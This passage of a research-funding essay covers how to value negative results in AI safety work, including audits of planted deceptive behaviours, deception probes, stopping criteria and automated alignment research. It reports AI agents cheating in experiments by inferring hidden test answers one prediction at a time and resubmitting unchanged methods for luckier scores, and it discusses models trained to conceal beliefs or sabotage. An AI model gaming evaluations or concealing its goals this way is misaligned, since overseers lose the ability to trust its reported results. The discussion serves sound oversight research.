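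Repeating the same search may not help much. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary conversation, compared with 8 with SAEs and 15 with two other tools. A manager should therefore ask for searches that use different tools and for the success rate on each type of behaviour, because a single average could hide a behaviour that the chosen tool almost never finds.

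Even the lower figures may be too optimistic for a real search. Sheshadri and colleagues told the investigator that there was a planted behaviour to find, whereas a real investigator does not know whether there is one. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that training on one narrow behaviour leaves artificially stronger traces in a model's activations than realistic training does.

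The bias can also run the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) point out that planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities, so that it repeats itself or stops explaining its answers. They tested a tool called the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, on 19 model organisms. It revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Using a damaged model organism as a control could therefore make the tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model. They suggest comparing each model organism with the original model on knowledge, conversation and how natural its reasoning looks.

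The most serious limit concerns deliberate deception, which many safety researchers most want to rule out. Smith and colleagues argue that training a model to lie may produce only a reflex, with no plan to mislead anyone. Researchers can try to plant a false belief and then train the model to conceal it, but if the concealment works, it is hard to confirm that the model ever acquired the belief. Smith and colleagues think it is more promising to plant beliefs that also affect what the model does, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes its advice.

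If researchers know an audit's detection rate, they can correct for the failures it missed. If an audit catches 30% of failures and finds three, the best estimate is that there were ten. The correction does not help when the audit finds nothing, since zero divided by any rate is zero. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that when the rate is unknown, such an audit gives only an upper limit on how well aligned the models are. The paper also warns that audits may get weaker as models grow, especially for behaviour that has survived because it evades them. Audited alignment could then stay flat while true alignment declined, and a detection rate measured on earlier models may be too high for later ones.

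The conclusion drawn from an empty search should be no broader than its controls. Anthropic examined its own models and another developer's, and reported that none was egregiously misaligned, although all showed some concerning behaviour in simulated settings. In separate work, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. That result is useful, but it does not cover covert sabotage. An empty search is also worth less if the developer used the same tests to guide training, because the developer may have adjusted the model until it passed them. The manager should ask for at least some tests that played no part in training.

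### When the defender blames the execution

Duhem's problem implies that a determined defender can always find another assumption to blame, and no list of questions can prevent this. But the defender has to show that a fault was likely, not just possible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 90%-power test in the first example was so badly broken that working and useless detectors were equally likely to fail it. A failed test would still lower the probability that the detector works from 20% to 4.6%. Even with a 50% chance that the test was broken, the probability would fall to 12.1%.

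The manager can also ask the defender which kind of fault they think the test had. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes audits that are invalid, because they compare the wrong things, from audits that are too small. It cites a study of 25 models in which contamination audits reached the right answer in only 201 of 335 cases, and both kinds of fault contributed. More data would fix a test that is too small, but would only increase confidence in an invalid test's wrong answer. A defender who cannot say which fault occurred, or what a fair test would look like, has given the manager little reason to continue.

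Many excuses for a negative result also cast doubt on the method's earlier successes. If 16 judges are too few to show that debate fails, a study with 19 judges is not strong evidence that it works. And if a model organism was not really lying when a probe failed to flag it, then flagging similar models is not evidence that the probe detects lying.

Sometimes the defender is right. Marks's objection to the SAE experiments was good and changed what the comparison of probes could show, but he also described a fairer test. The manager can take such an objection seriously by recording the result as inconclusive on the disputed point and accepting the rest.

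### When the manager is not an expert

The opposite worry is that managers know too little to answer these questions. ARPA-E's own team lacked the materials science to solve GE's problem, and an AI safety funder may have a single manager covering interpretability, debate and formal verification.

A manager with little technical knowledge can still check whether the team ran a positive control, chose its smallest effect of interest in advance and kept a list of failed variations. Navaie's code includes a rubric for scoring papers on practices of this kind, such as whether they report failures alongside successes. In a trial on eight alignment papers, the scores had an agreement of 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that people can apply such a checklist consistently, though eight papers is a small sample. It does not show that papers with high scores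 are more often right.

Judging whether a baseline was strong, or whether a control resembled the real problem, takes expertise. Even specialists can get this wrong at first, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they tested SAEs. A manager should pay outsiders to answer these questions, preferably one who hopes the method works and one who prefers a rival method. If they agree that the test was fair, the manager does not need to understand every detail.

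If they disagree, or nobody can say whether the control was good, the manager can borrow a rule from Navaie's rubric, which gives the lower of two scores unless the evidence for the higher one is explicit. The manager would then record a negative result as inconclusive until someone can show that it is a refutation.

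## When a refutation is worth paying for

A negative result is useful to a funder only if somebody acts differently because of it. Suppose that continuing an agenda would cost £10 million, and that its results would be worth £80 million if it worked. The funder gives it a 20% chance of working. With no further evidence, the funder should continue, because the expected gain is

0.2 × £80m − £10m = £6m

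### What a test is worth

Now suppose the funder can run a test first. The test has 90% power and a 5% false positive rate, like the good test in the previous section. It will come out negative 78% of the time, and the chance that the agenda works then falls to 2.6%. Continuing would bring in about £2 million on average and cost £10 million, so the funder should stop. That saves £10 million in 78% of cases, but in 2% of cases the funder gives up an agenda that would have worked:

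0.78 × £10m − 0.02 × £80m = £6.2m

The funder should therefore pay up to £6.2 million for the test, fairly close to the £8 million a perfect test would be worth.

If the power is 30%, the agenda still has a 15.6% chance of working after a negative result. Continuing would bring in £12.4 million on average, which is more than it costs. The funder would therefore continue whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing, and a funder who chose it because it was cheap would have wasted the money. With these figures, a test needs about 46% power before it is worth anything. Each further ten percentage points of power add £1.4 million to its value.

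The value also depends on how confident the funder was to begin with. The table uses the test with 90% power throughout.

| Initial chance that the agenda works | Decision without a test | Effect of a negative result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stop | None | £2.7m |
| 20% | Continue | Funder stops | £6.2m |
| 40% | Continue | Funder stops | £2.9m |
| 60% | Continue | None | £0 |

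At 5%, all the value comes from the chance of a positive result, which would persuade the funder to continue. A refutation would only confirm the funder's earlier decision to stop. At 60%, the agenda would still have a 13.6% chance of working after a negative result, which is just enough to justify the £10 million.

The £80 million is the least certain number here, since nobody knows how to price a safer AI system. Someone who thinks success would be worth £800 million should continue even after the good test comes out negative, because a 2.6% chance of £800 million is worth about £20 million. People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe may reason like this about every agenda, and then no realistic test would persuade them to stop funding one. But the £10 million could go to another agenda with equally high stakes. The funder then has to ask which agenda is more likely to work, and a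 negative result can change the answer.

### The case for counting refutations as deliverables

The £6.2 million is the benefit to only one funder. If two other funders faced the same choice and believed the result, the test would be worth another £12.4 million to them. No single funder has a reason to pay for that extra benefit, so without some reward for publishing refutations there will probably be too few of them. But if all three funders abandon an agenda because of one wrong result, nobody may be left to discover the error.

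A refutation can also warn developers who are relying on a method that does not work. A company that trusted Apollo Research's original figure for its deception probe would have expected to miss at most 4 in 100 deceptive responses. Cooney and Africa's corrected figure is about 27 in 100. The warning is valuable even if no funder planned to spend more on the probe.

Stopping an agenda also frees its researchers, who may be scarcer than money. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. DeepMind's interpretability team could take up other topics after it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This benefit depends on timing, because a refutation in the last month of a grant frees hardly anyone.

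The strongest reason to count refutations as milestones may be that it makes honest reporting easier. A team whose next grant depends on success will be tempted to present a negative result as a positive one. If teams in the example did this half the time, the funder would stop only half as often as it should, and the value of the test would fall from £6.2 million to £3.1 million. It would then be worth spending up to £3.1 million per test to make teams willing to report bad news. How often safety researchers disguise failures is unknown, so the true figure could be much smaller, but accepting a refutation as a deliverable costs very little.

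### The case against

Refuting an approach makes no AI system safer. After Farquhar and colleagues refuted the claim that contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a model's knowledge, developers still had no reliable way to find it. A programme that produced only refutations would therefore have failed, and the saving in the example is real only if the funder has a better use for the £10 million. The same limitation applies to most research on whether a safety method works, even when the research finds that it does, because nobody is safer until a developer uses the method.

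Critics can also point out that there are too many possible approaches to eliminate one by one. Suppose 100 approaches were equally promising and exactly one worked. Refuting one would raise the chance of each of the others from 1% to 1.01%. At that rate, funders would do better to look for the approach that works.

This is a good argument against refuting approaches at random, but it is weaker against refutations that cover many approaches at once. The theorem about CCS applies to any probe trained with the CCS loss, however large the model, and Li and colleagues' result on debate limits every protocol that treats human judgment as a black box. Funders also usually choose among a handful of agendas that already use money and staff, rather than among all possible approaches, so removing one can make a large difference.

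The most practical worry is that researchers will choose weak targets. If a funder pays for refutations, the easiest way to earn the money is to refute a claim that hardly anyone believes, or a version of a popular claim that its supporters would not recognise as their own. The result could be statistically sound but useless, as in the 5% row of the table.

### Conditions that would limit abuse

Before paying for a test, a funder can guard against weak targets by asking the research team who would act differently after a negative result. This might be a company that uses the method or another funder about to renew a grant. If the team cannot name anyone, the refutation is probably not worth much. The funder should also ask a supporter of the method to confirm that the test addresses a claim that supporters hold.

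The team should receive the same payment whether or not the claim survives. Otherwise the funder would replace an incentive to report false successes with an incentive to report false failures. Equal payment removes the bias that the funder controls, though a researcher who has built a career on the method, or on criticising it, may still be biased.

Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute high-profile claims. Teams would compete for the grants by proposing credible ways to test those claims. Limiting the grants to high-profile claims would exclude many weak targets, and the fixed share would prevent refutation from crowding out the search for methods that work. A funder with £10 million a year would set aside £500,000 to £1 million, well below the value of one good test in the example.

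Navaie's code also includes seven measures against gaming. One is a lottery that would decide which of the most consequential safety claims an independent team checks, so that a lab could not avoid a check by understating the importance of its strongest claims. Another is a public channel for reporting errors. Navaie accepts that a wealthy organisation could still produce convincing but hollow evidence, and describes the code as a proposal that needs trials. A lab that adopted it alone would also bear costs that its competitors did not, so funders have good reason to impose the rules on everyone they fund.

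### How researchers publish negative results now

Safety researchers seem to rarely publish their failures. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten alignment papers, only one met the standard for complete reporting, although nine discussed their limitations substantively. The true share of papers that report completely could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. In a separate check of eight influential papers, all scored zero for full reporting, but that score also covered conflicts of interest and procedures for correcting errors, so it does not show that all eight teams hid negative results. Still, authors appear much more willing to say that their method might have weaknesses than to describe the experiments in which it failed.

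The new Alignment Journal may give researchers somewhere to publish negative results. It says it wants more of them, including impossibility theorems, refutations of published work, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the authors can explain why they failed. It began by inviting selected authors to submit, and planned to open to everyone in October 2026.

However, the journal is open only to certain kinds of negative result. A submission's claim should still matter if you removed any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The refutation of CCS would fit well, because it combined a theorem with experiments. DeepMind's result on SAEs might not, because the journal expects to decline interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The journal would probably also reject a careful test showing that one commercial detector fails on one model, even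 though the detector's users would badly want to know.

The journal also plans to pay reviewers, which could help with the shortage of independent checking. It proposes roughly $500–2,000 per review, with about $3,000 per paper as a reasonable average. It estimates that a typical American research paper costs $50,000–200,000 to produce, so the reviews would add 1.5–6% to that cost. One reviewer would also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. For a negative result, that summary could give a funder an outside opinion on how much the paper had refuted.

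Researchers can also post negative results on arXiv, a free server for papers that have not been peer reviewed, but since 1 October 2026 each person can submit only two new papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers written with AI tools. The server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. According to The Insider, its volunteer moderators increasingly see thin papers on narrow topics and work that authors have split into several parts. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but a joint paper counts only towards the limit of the person who uploads it.

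Few researchers finish more than two papers a month, so the limit will rarely stop anyone from publishing a substantial refutation. It matters more to someone who uses AI to run hundreds of experiments and wants a record of each failure. A short report that one method failed could also look like the thin papers that moderators complain about. Avasthi (2026) objects that human moderators' time, rather than the amount of science people are doing, now determines how much enters the record. That is a fair criticism of the limit, but a searchable database of small negative results would be easier to use than hundreds of separate papers.

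### What automated research does to the price

AI systems can now run some safety experiments themselves, which makes many negative results very cheap. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to provide the training labels for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

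(trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The AI agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The models were small, at 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. When the researchers applied the agents' best method to other tasks, it recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding.

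The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, but it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes a different one, which had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. The researchers suspect the failure was their fault, because they asked the model for its preferences in only one very simple way. The result is therefore inconclusive about the idea they tried, and it doesn't test the method that recovered 97% of the gap.

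*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a better idea of the price. Agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, five agents worked for up to 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, and the researchers scored roughly 150 of their methods. Each method therefore cost no more than about $6, plus the cost of about half an hour on one GPU. The human researchers who proposed methods for comparison earned $150 an hour for up to eight hours each, so a single human idea could cost $1,200 before anyone tested it.

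Cheap experiments partly address the complaint that there are too many approaches to test, and they make it less important to guess which ones are hopeless. Wen and colleagues say that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. One successful method, which recovered 93% of the gap, even used CCS. The agents compared its answers with the weak teacher's labels and gave more weight to examples on which the two agreed, instead of relying on CCS alone to find the truth. Refuting a claim about a method is therefore not a reason to ban the method.

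But the 150 experiments did not each test a different approach. Anthropic reports that 98% of the agents' proposals on sycophancy used the same published technique. Many of the failures are also weak evidence about larger models. In the weak-to-strong study, ideas that involved reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed, and Wen and colleagues think this was because the models were too small. If they are right, a funder who recorded those failures as refutations would be wrongly blaming the ideas rather than the size of the models.

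Running so many experiments also produces more false successes. If 150 useless methods each had a 5% chance of passing a test, seven or eight would pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of 150 noisy scores will be too high, and they checked the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Some agents also cheated. In the weak-to-strong study, they worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. In the later study, a monitor found cheating in 2.4% of runs, including some where agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

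Automation makes it easier to keep the kind of record the National Academies recommended for ARPA-E. Wen and colleagues point out that the agents log every failed idea by default, whereas people usually publish only what worked. Chen and colleagues also made each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. The agent could not change the paper afterwards, so it could not invent a new rationale for a failure. Other researchers can read these logs to see what the agent tried, and they have a better chance of telling whether a failure came from a bad idea or a bug.

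Testing at production scale is still harder, but possible. In the later project, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the task and method were different, this does not overturn the negative result on Sonnet 4, but it makes it less likely that automated research works only on small models.

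Anthropic suggests that the main difficulty in alignment research could shift from thinking of ideas to evaluating them. If so, funders should pay for work that is still expensive, such as building a benchmark that agents cannot game or repeating an important failure on a production model. They should not pay a fixed sum per refutation, because a team could produce hundreds with a few thousand dollars of computing.

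Refutations have also become cheaper only for problems that a computer can score. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and set aside harder problems such as finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. Nobody has a reliable answer key for these harder problems, so a convincing refutation will still take a lot of skilled human work.

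## Stopping criteria written before the work begins

A funder willing to pay for refutations still has to decide which results will end the work. If it decides after seeing the results, the team can argue that the threshold was too high or the test unfair, and a programme manager who chose the project may be happy to agree. Researchers in several fields try to prevent this by committing to criteria before they have any data.

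In pre-registration, researchers file a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They can still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. A kill criterion is used to decide whether to continue the project, rather than whether to publish a paper.

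Researchers can pre-register a stopping rule that lets the work continue even if every hypothesis fails. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested whether, after a user had tried to mislead a language model, a probe could predict the model's correctness better than the model's own stated confidence could. The researchers pre-registered two hypotheses and a stopping rule. Neither hypothesis met its bar, and they had specified in advance that they would continue in that case. They reported the failures openly and labelled nearly everything that followed as exploratory. The pre-registration was honest, but a funder could not have used the rule as a kill criterion.

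### What happens when researchers commit in advance

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and also found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports.

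These comparisons suggest that ordinary papers leave out many failures, but they cannot prove it. Researchers who choose registered reports may be more careful than others, or may use the format for riskier ideas because publication is guaranteed. Pre-registration without a journal's promise to publish may do much less. Results were positive in 69% of 193 pre-registered psychology studies and 68% of 193 similar studies without pre-registration.

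*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the NHLBI, a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

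Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, many could have reported a success. But every trial in the sample switched to registration at the same time, so the effect of registration is hard to separate from anything else that changed around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin found that researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods, so tougher comparisons probably do not explain the drop. They say that their study cannot establish the cause.

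These studies are indirect evidence for a funder of safety research. They measured how often researchers report success, not whether funders make better decisions when they fix stopping rules in advance. They also come from fields where researchers usually want a positive result. A team that gets credit for refutations could use the same freedom to produce a negative result. Pre-registration should make that harder too, but these studies did not test whether it does.

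### A criterion for a deception detector

Suppose a lie detector already catches 80% of lies, and a team hopes that its new detector will catch 85%. The funder first has to work out how many lies the test needs. With the usual 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and 80% power, the number for each detector is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the two catch rates vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference the team wants to detect. The funder should ask for about 1,000 lies per detector, because some will turn out to be mislabeled. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points instead of 5 would take about 3,800.

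The formula assumes that each detector gets its own set of lies. Testing both on the same lies usually takes fewer, because only the lies on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagreed on 15% of lies, about 470 lies would be enough to test both. A cautious funder might still ask for 1,000, since nobody knows beforehand how often the detectors will disagree.

A full criterion could then look like this:

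| Part | What the funder and the team agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new detector catches at least 5 percentage points more lies than the existing one |
| Scope | A failure ends work on this detector, not on lie detection in general |
| Baseline | The existing detector, retrained on the same data as the new one |
| Metric | The share of lies caught when 1% of honest answers raise a false alarm |
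| Test setting | One named model, questioned directly, with no earlier conversation |
| Positive control | Both detectors catch at least 95% of simple lies told under instruction; if not, the team has one month to fix the test |
| Sample | 1,000 lies and 5,000 honest answers, none of them used in training |
| Date | Month 18 of a 36-month project |
| Continue | The new detector leads by 4 points or more |
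| Stop | It leads by less than 2 points, or trails |
| Middle zone | It leads by at least 2 points but less than 4; the team repeats the test once, on new cases, within three months, and continues only if the new lead is 3 points or more |
| Who decides | The programme manager, using scores calculated by someone outside the team |
| Who may waive it | The funder's head of research, who must publish the reasons within 30 days |

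The threshold for continuing is below 5 points because a detector with a true 5-point lead will often score a little lower by chance. Under these rules, such a detector has a 72% chance of continuing immediately and a 24% chance of a repeat, and it survives 93% of the time overall. A detector no better than the old one survives only 2% of the time. One with a true lead of 2.5 points survives about 36% of the time, so the criterion is much less decisive about modest improvements.

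The middle zone keeps a near miss from ending a project, and because only one repeat is allowed, the team can't rerun the test until it passes by chance. The plan in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) has a similar zone. Its central prediction is that instructed reasoning makes decisions worse under a certain kind of uncertainty. If the data show with more than 95% probability that reasoning does harm, but the harm is below three percentage points, the prediction counts as false. If the harm is between three and six points, the result is inconclusive.

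A stopping criterion has to specify the test setting because small changes to the setting can reverse the conclusion. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model that deliberately underperformed at maths about its hidden goal, and their probe separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.63. When the conversation already included a maths question and the model's answer to it, the AUROC rose to 0.93. A team that could choose the setting after seeing the results could report either a poor detector or a good one.

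The test counts only if the positive control succeeds. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which describes a series of mostly pre-registered experiments on deception in language models, applies a similar rule. When a check shows that an experimental manipulation failed, the paper still reports the comparison but does not treat it as evidence about that manipulation.

### Stopping halfway

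A team can sometimes tell that a test will fail before finishing it. Many clinical trials have a futility rule, which lets the organisers stop early if the treatment is very unlikely to show a benefit by the end. In 2011, for example, the NHLBI ended AIM-HIGH, one of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, about 18 months early because adding niacin to statins was not preventing heart attacks or strokes.

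Futility rules often use conditional power, which is the probability that a study will succeed given its results so far and an assumption about the remaining data. Suppose the team has tested each detector on 500 of its 1,000 lies, and the new one trails by 1 point. To finish with the 2-point lead that would keep it out of the stop zone, it must lead by 5 points on the remaining 500. If its true lead is the 5 points the team hoped for, the chance of that is 50%. If it truly trails by 1 point, as it has so far, the chance is about 1%.

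A funder that stopped whenever conditional power fell below 20% would continue under the first assumption and stop under the second, so the criterion has to specify which to use. Assuming the hoped-for effect is more forgiving and seems fairer early on, when a few unlucky cases can produce a bad trend. The funder also has to allow for the extra risk of stopping a good detector, since each early look is another chance for it to fail by bad luck.

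Running a detector on 1,000 transcripts may take only hours, so a futility rule would save little time. It could save months if people have to create and check each lie by hand.

### Criteria that fired

Some machine learning researchers have set kill criteria for their own work and reported what happened. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a small neural network would suddenly acquire an ability during training. The paper includes a "kill ledger", which lists four pre-registered criteria that fired:

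- In one set of training runs, no forecasting method could keep false alarms down to 5%.
- Thresholds fitted in one domain did not work in another.
- A probe that needed no labels had seemed to give 34,200 training steps of warning. It turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's own changes to the training process, not the approaching ability.
- No single training setting accounted for the gap between the warning and the ability.

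Each of these failures ruled out one idea without ending the whole project, and Howe used them to design later tests. Howe also tried to make the paper's main warning signal fail by training networks on an artificial language in which the signal would be misleading. The signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not form. Combining it with a second signal removed the false alarms.

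The ledger also includes mistakes in the registered plans. Howe had planned to compare forecasts by how well they ranked the runs from earliest to latest. By that measure, a simple rule based on the network's training error tied with the main signal. But the simple rule typically gave 50 steps of warning and the main signal gave 975. The registered measure did not account for the amount of warning, which is what made a forecast useful.

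The list makes the successful forecasts more credible, because readers can see what else Howe tried. But the networks were small, most of the language-model work concerned one well-understood ability, and Howe registered the plans in a public code repository with no third party to check them.

*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) applied the approach to a whole agenda, built on the hypothesis that ideas from solid-state physics could make language models smaller or cheaper to run. An AI agent carried out the experiments over three months under rules for passing or shelving each idea. Of 18 completed studies, 17 were negative.

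The rules also blocked a costlier study that would have required rented computing power. Lu had decided to run it only if at least 80% of attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, behaved as the physics predicted. In GPT-2-medium, the predicted pattern was the best fit for 2 of 384 heads. The pilot experiments on the five main ideas took less than five hours of computing in total, so checking first used very little computing compared with what it could save.

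Lu's experience also shows that bad data can make a criterion give the wrong result. On average, 84% of the positions in the analysed text were padding (filler with no content), and this triggered one of the rules for shelving the idea. Once Lu excluded the padding, that rule no longer applied, but the idea still failed because it had broken a second rule by a wide margin. The padding had also helped another check to pass, with a correlation of 0.52 against a pass mark of 0.40. Without padding, the correlation was 0.05. Pre-registration prevented Lu from moving the thresholds, but it could not reveal the problem with the data.

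Lu had software meant to block publication of any result that had not been registered beforehand, but later found no evidence that anyone had ever connected the software. The software's method for finding numerical claims also misread the "K" in "50K tokens" as kelvin, a unit of temperature.

Before each paid experiment in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote down which results would let the work continue and which would end it. A ledger then linked each rule to its verdict. The researchers say they would have preferred to avoid two of the verdicts, one of which stopped work on a predictor.

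It is unclear how many AI safety funders require anything like this. ARIA's April 2025 call came fairly close with its metrics and predicted scores, but did not fix the milestones in advance. Navaie's rubric would help funders interpret a result, but not decide when to stop funding the work.

### The case against deciding early

The best-known argument against strict termination is Gustavo Manso's 2011 theory, which the National Academies cited in defence of ARPA-E's flexibility. Manso argues that exploration needs long time horizons and tolerance of failure, while short-term performance pay and strict termination suit research that improves a known technology.

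An example with invented numbers shows why. An established method succeeds 50% of the time. A new method has an even chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time, or bad, in which case it succeeds 10% of the time. On average it succeeds 45% of the time, so a researcher who mainly wants to pass the first review will choose the established method. But suppose the researcher has two attempts, and returns to the established method if the new one fails. The expected number of successes is then

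0.45 + (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1²) + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.05

compared with 1.00 for using the established method twice. The funder would prefer the researcher to explore, but a harsh first review discourages it.

This is a good reason not to punish researchers for early failures, but a much weaker reason to keep funding the method that failed. The researcher in the example drops the new method after one failure, and exploring would be less worthwhile if they didn't. A funder could therefore end work on a detector and let the same team spend the rest of the grant on something else. The team would then have less reason to fear a bad result or to choose a project that is unlikely to fail.

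A more practical objection is that the funder has to choose thresholds when it knows least about the work. Lu twice registered plans that required a million tokens from a dataset of only about 250,000. Another of Lu's studies committed to a measure that turned out to be the least informative of the three available. One remedy is to run a short pilot first. The team could spend three months measuring the baseline score and the noise in the test, then agree on the threshold before the main experiment. This would not suit theoretical work, where nobody may be able to describe a decisive result even after a pilot.

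Teams can also satisfy a criterion without achieving its purpose. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, required at least eight cases for a confirmatory result, and the researchers had only five. They could have reached eight by adding weak models, but declined because that would have gamed the rule. A funder cannot count on every team to do the same. In the worked criterion, the funder controls the test cases and someone outside the team calculates the scores, so the easiest remaining way to game it is probably to neglect the baseline. Requiring the team to retrain the existing detector on the same data helps, but does not guarantee that the team will put equal effort into it.

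AI changes so quickly that a criterion about a named model could be out of date by month 18. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a way around this. Researchers pre-register their experiment along with rules for which future models are eligible, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This is mainly meant to stop them from adjusting prompts until a model gives the answer they want, since they can't tune an experiment to a model that doesn't exist yet.

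Thomas and colleagues tried this on tasks with a known answer. In one, language models looked for AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so any substantial share they reported was false. In about 74% of cases on this task and 73% on another, a set-up that produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next. In a pre-registered test, six of the seven set-ups that had produced false findings on the previous model did not do so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible new model.

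A funder could adapt this for the deception detector by naming eligible families of models instead of a single model. It would have to allow extra time for the team to retrain the probe on the new model's activations. The funder could also add a condition for obsolescence, such as ending the project if simply asking an ordinary model to spot the lies works as well as the detector.

### What a criterion would have done in the earlier cases

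At GE, an early deadline for a working reactor might have ended or restructured the magnet project well before month 15. The criterion would have needed a separate outcome for late equipment, because otherwise the funder might have recorded the delay as evidence against the material.

A kill criterion written in advance would probably not have changed DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although one based only on the probing experiment would have been stricter than the team's own judgement, which also took other studies into account. A criterion set in 2023, before so much money went into SAEs, could have helped more.

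Contrast-consistent search (CCS) would have passed an ordinary stopping criterion. The funder would have had to think of distracting features before anyone had shown that they mattered to write a criterion that caught its flaw.

The debate experiments are the clearest warning against a broad stopping criterion, which would have ended the work in 2022, just before its best result with human judges. Allowing one repeat would not have helped, because the second study also failed. A narrower criterion that covered only prepared arguments would have allowed the funder to end those experiments and let the interactive version begin.

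MIRI's private project might have ended at about the same time even with a deadline for answering Soares's question about capping an optimiser, but the deadline would have given donors something to check. Theoretical work often makes unplanned progress, so missing the deadline should probably have triggered a review rather than automatically ending the project.

The useful stopping criterion for ARIA's £18 million award would have specified the scores at which ordinary models would make a dedicated team unnecessary.

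### Fixed rules, discretion and published waivers

A fixed rule makes a funder stop even when it is reluctant to, and the team knows in advance what would end its funding. But the rule cannot allow for setbacks such as a broken reactor or a researcher's illness, which is partly why ARPA-E refused to adopt one. Any mistake in the criterion, such as Lu's padding, also carries over into the funding decision.

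Discretion solves these problems but makes it hard to tell good judgement from procrastination, especially if the records do not show why a manager changed a milestone, as at ARPA-E. Managers may also be reluctant to end projects they chose themselves.

A waivable rule makes stopping the default, and anyone with the authority to overrule it has to explain why in public. We can use the worked criterion to estimate how strong those reasons should be. Suppose that 20% of proposed detectors have the hoped-for 5-point lead and the rest are no better than the old one. After a verdict to stop, the chance that the detector has that lead falls to about 1.7%. If continuing costs £10 million and success is worth £80 million, as in the earlier example, continuing makes sense only if that chance is at least 12.5%. To justify continuing, the head of research would need new evidence that is at least eight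 times as likely to appear if the detector has the lead as if it doesn't.

Proof that half the test cases were mislabeled could easily meet that standard, because the test would then have hardly measured the detector. The team's continued enthusiasm would not, since most teams are enthusiastic about their work whether or not it succeeds.

Published waivers would also let the funder check its own judgement. After 20 waivers, it could count how many of the projects went on to succeed. If almost none did, it should make waivers harder to get. If many did, its stopping criteria are probably too strict. When the reasons for a waiver involve a researcher's health or a company's secrets, the funder could publish a short summary and keep the details for its board.

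The requirement to publish would also help against outside pressure. In 2025, the US Department of Energy presented political decisions as technical ones. A funder would find that harder to do if it had to name the criterion each project had missed.

None of the studies above compares these three arrangements directly, so the choice between them is a matter of judgement. Waivable rules seem best for projects like the deception detector, where people can agree on a fair test in advance. For early theoretical work, a funder might do better with a fixed review date and a manager who is free to decide, provided the manager publishes the reasons for continuing.
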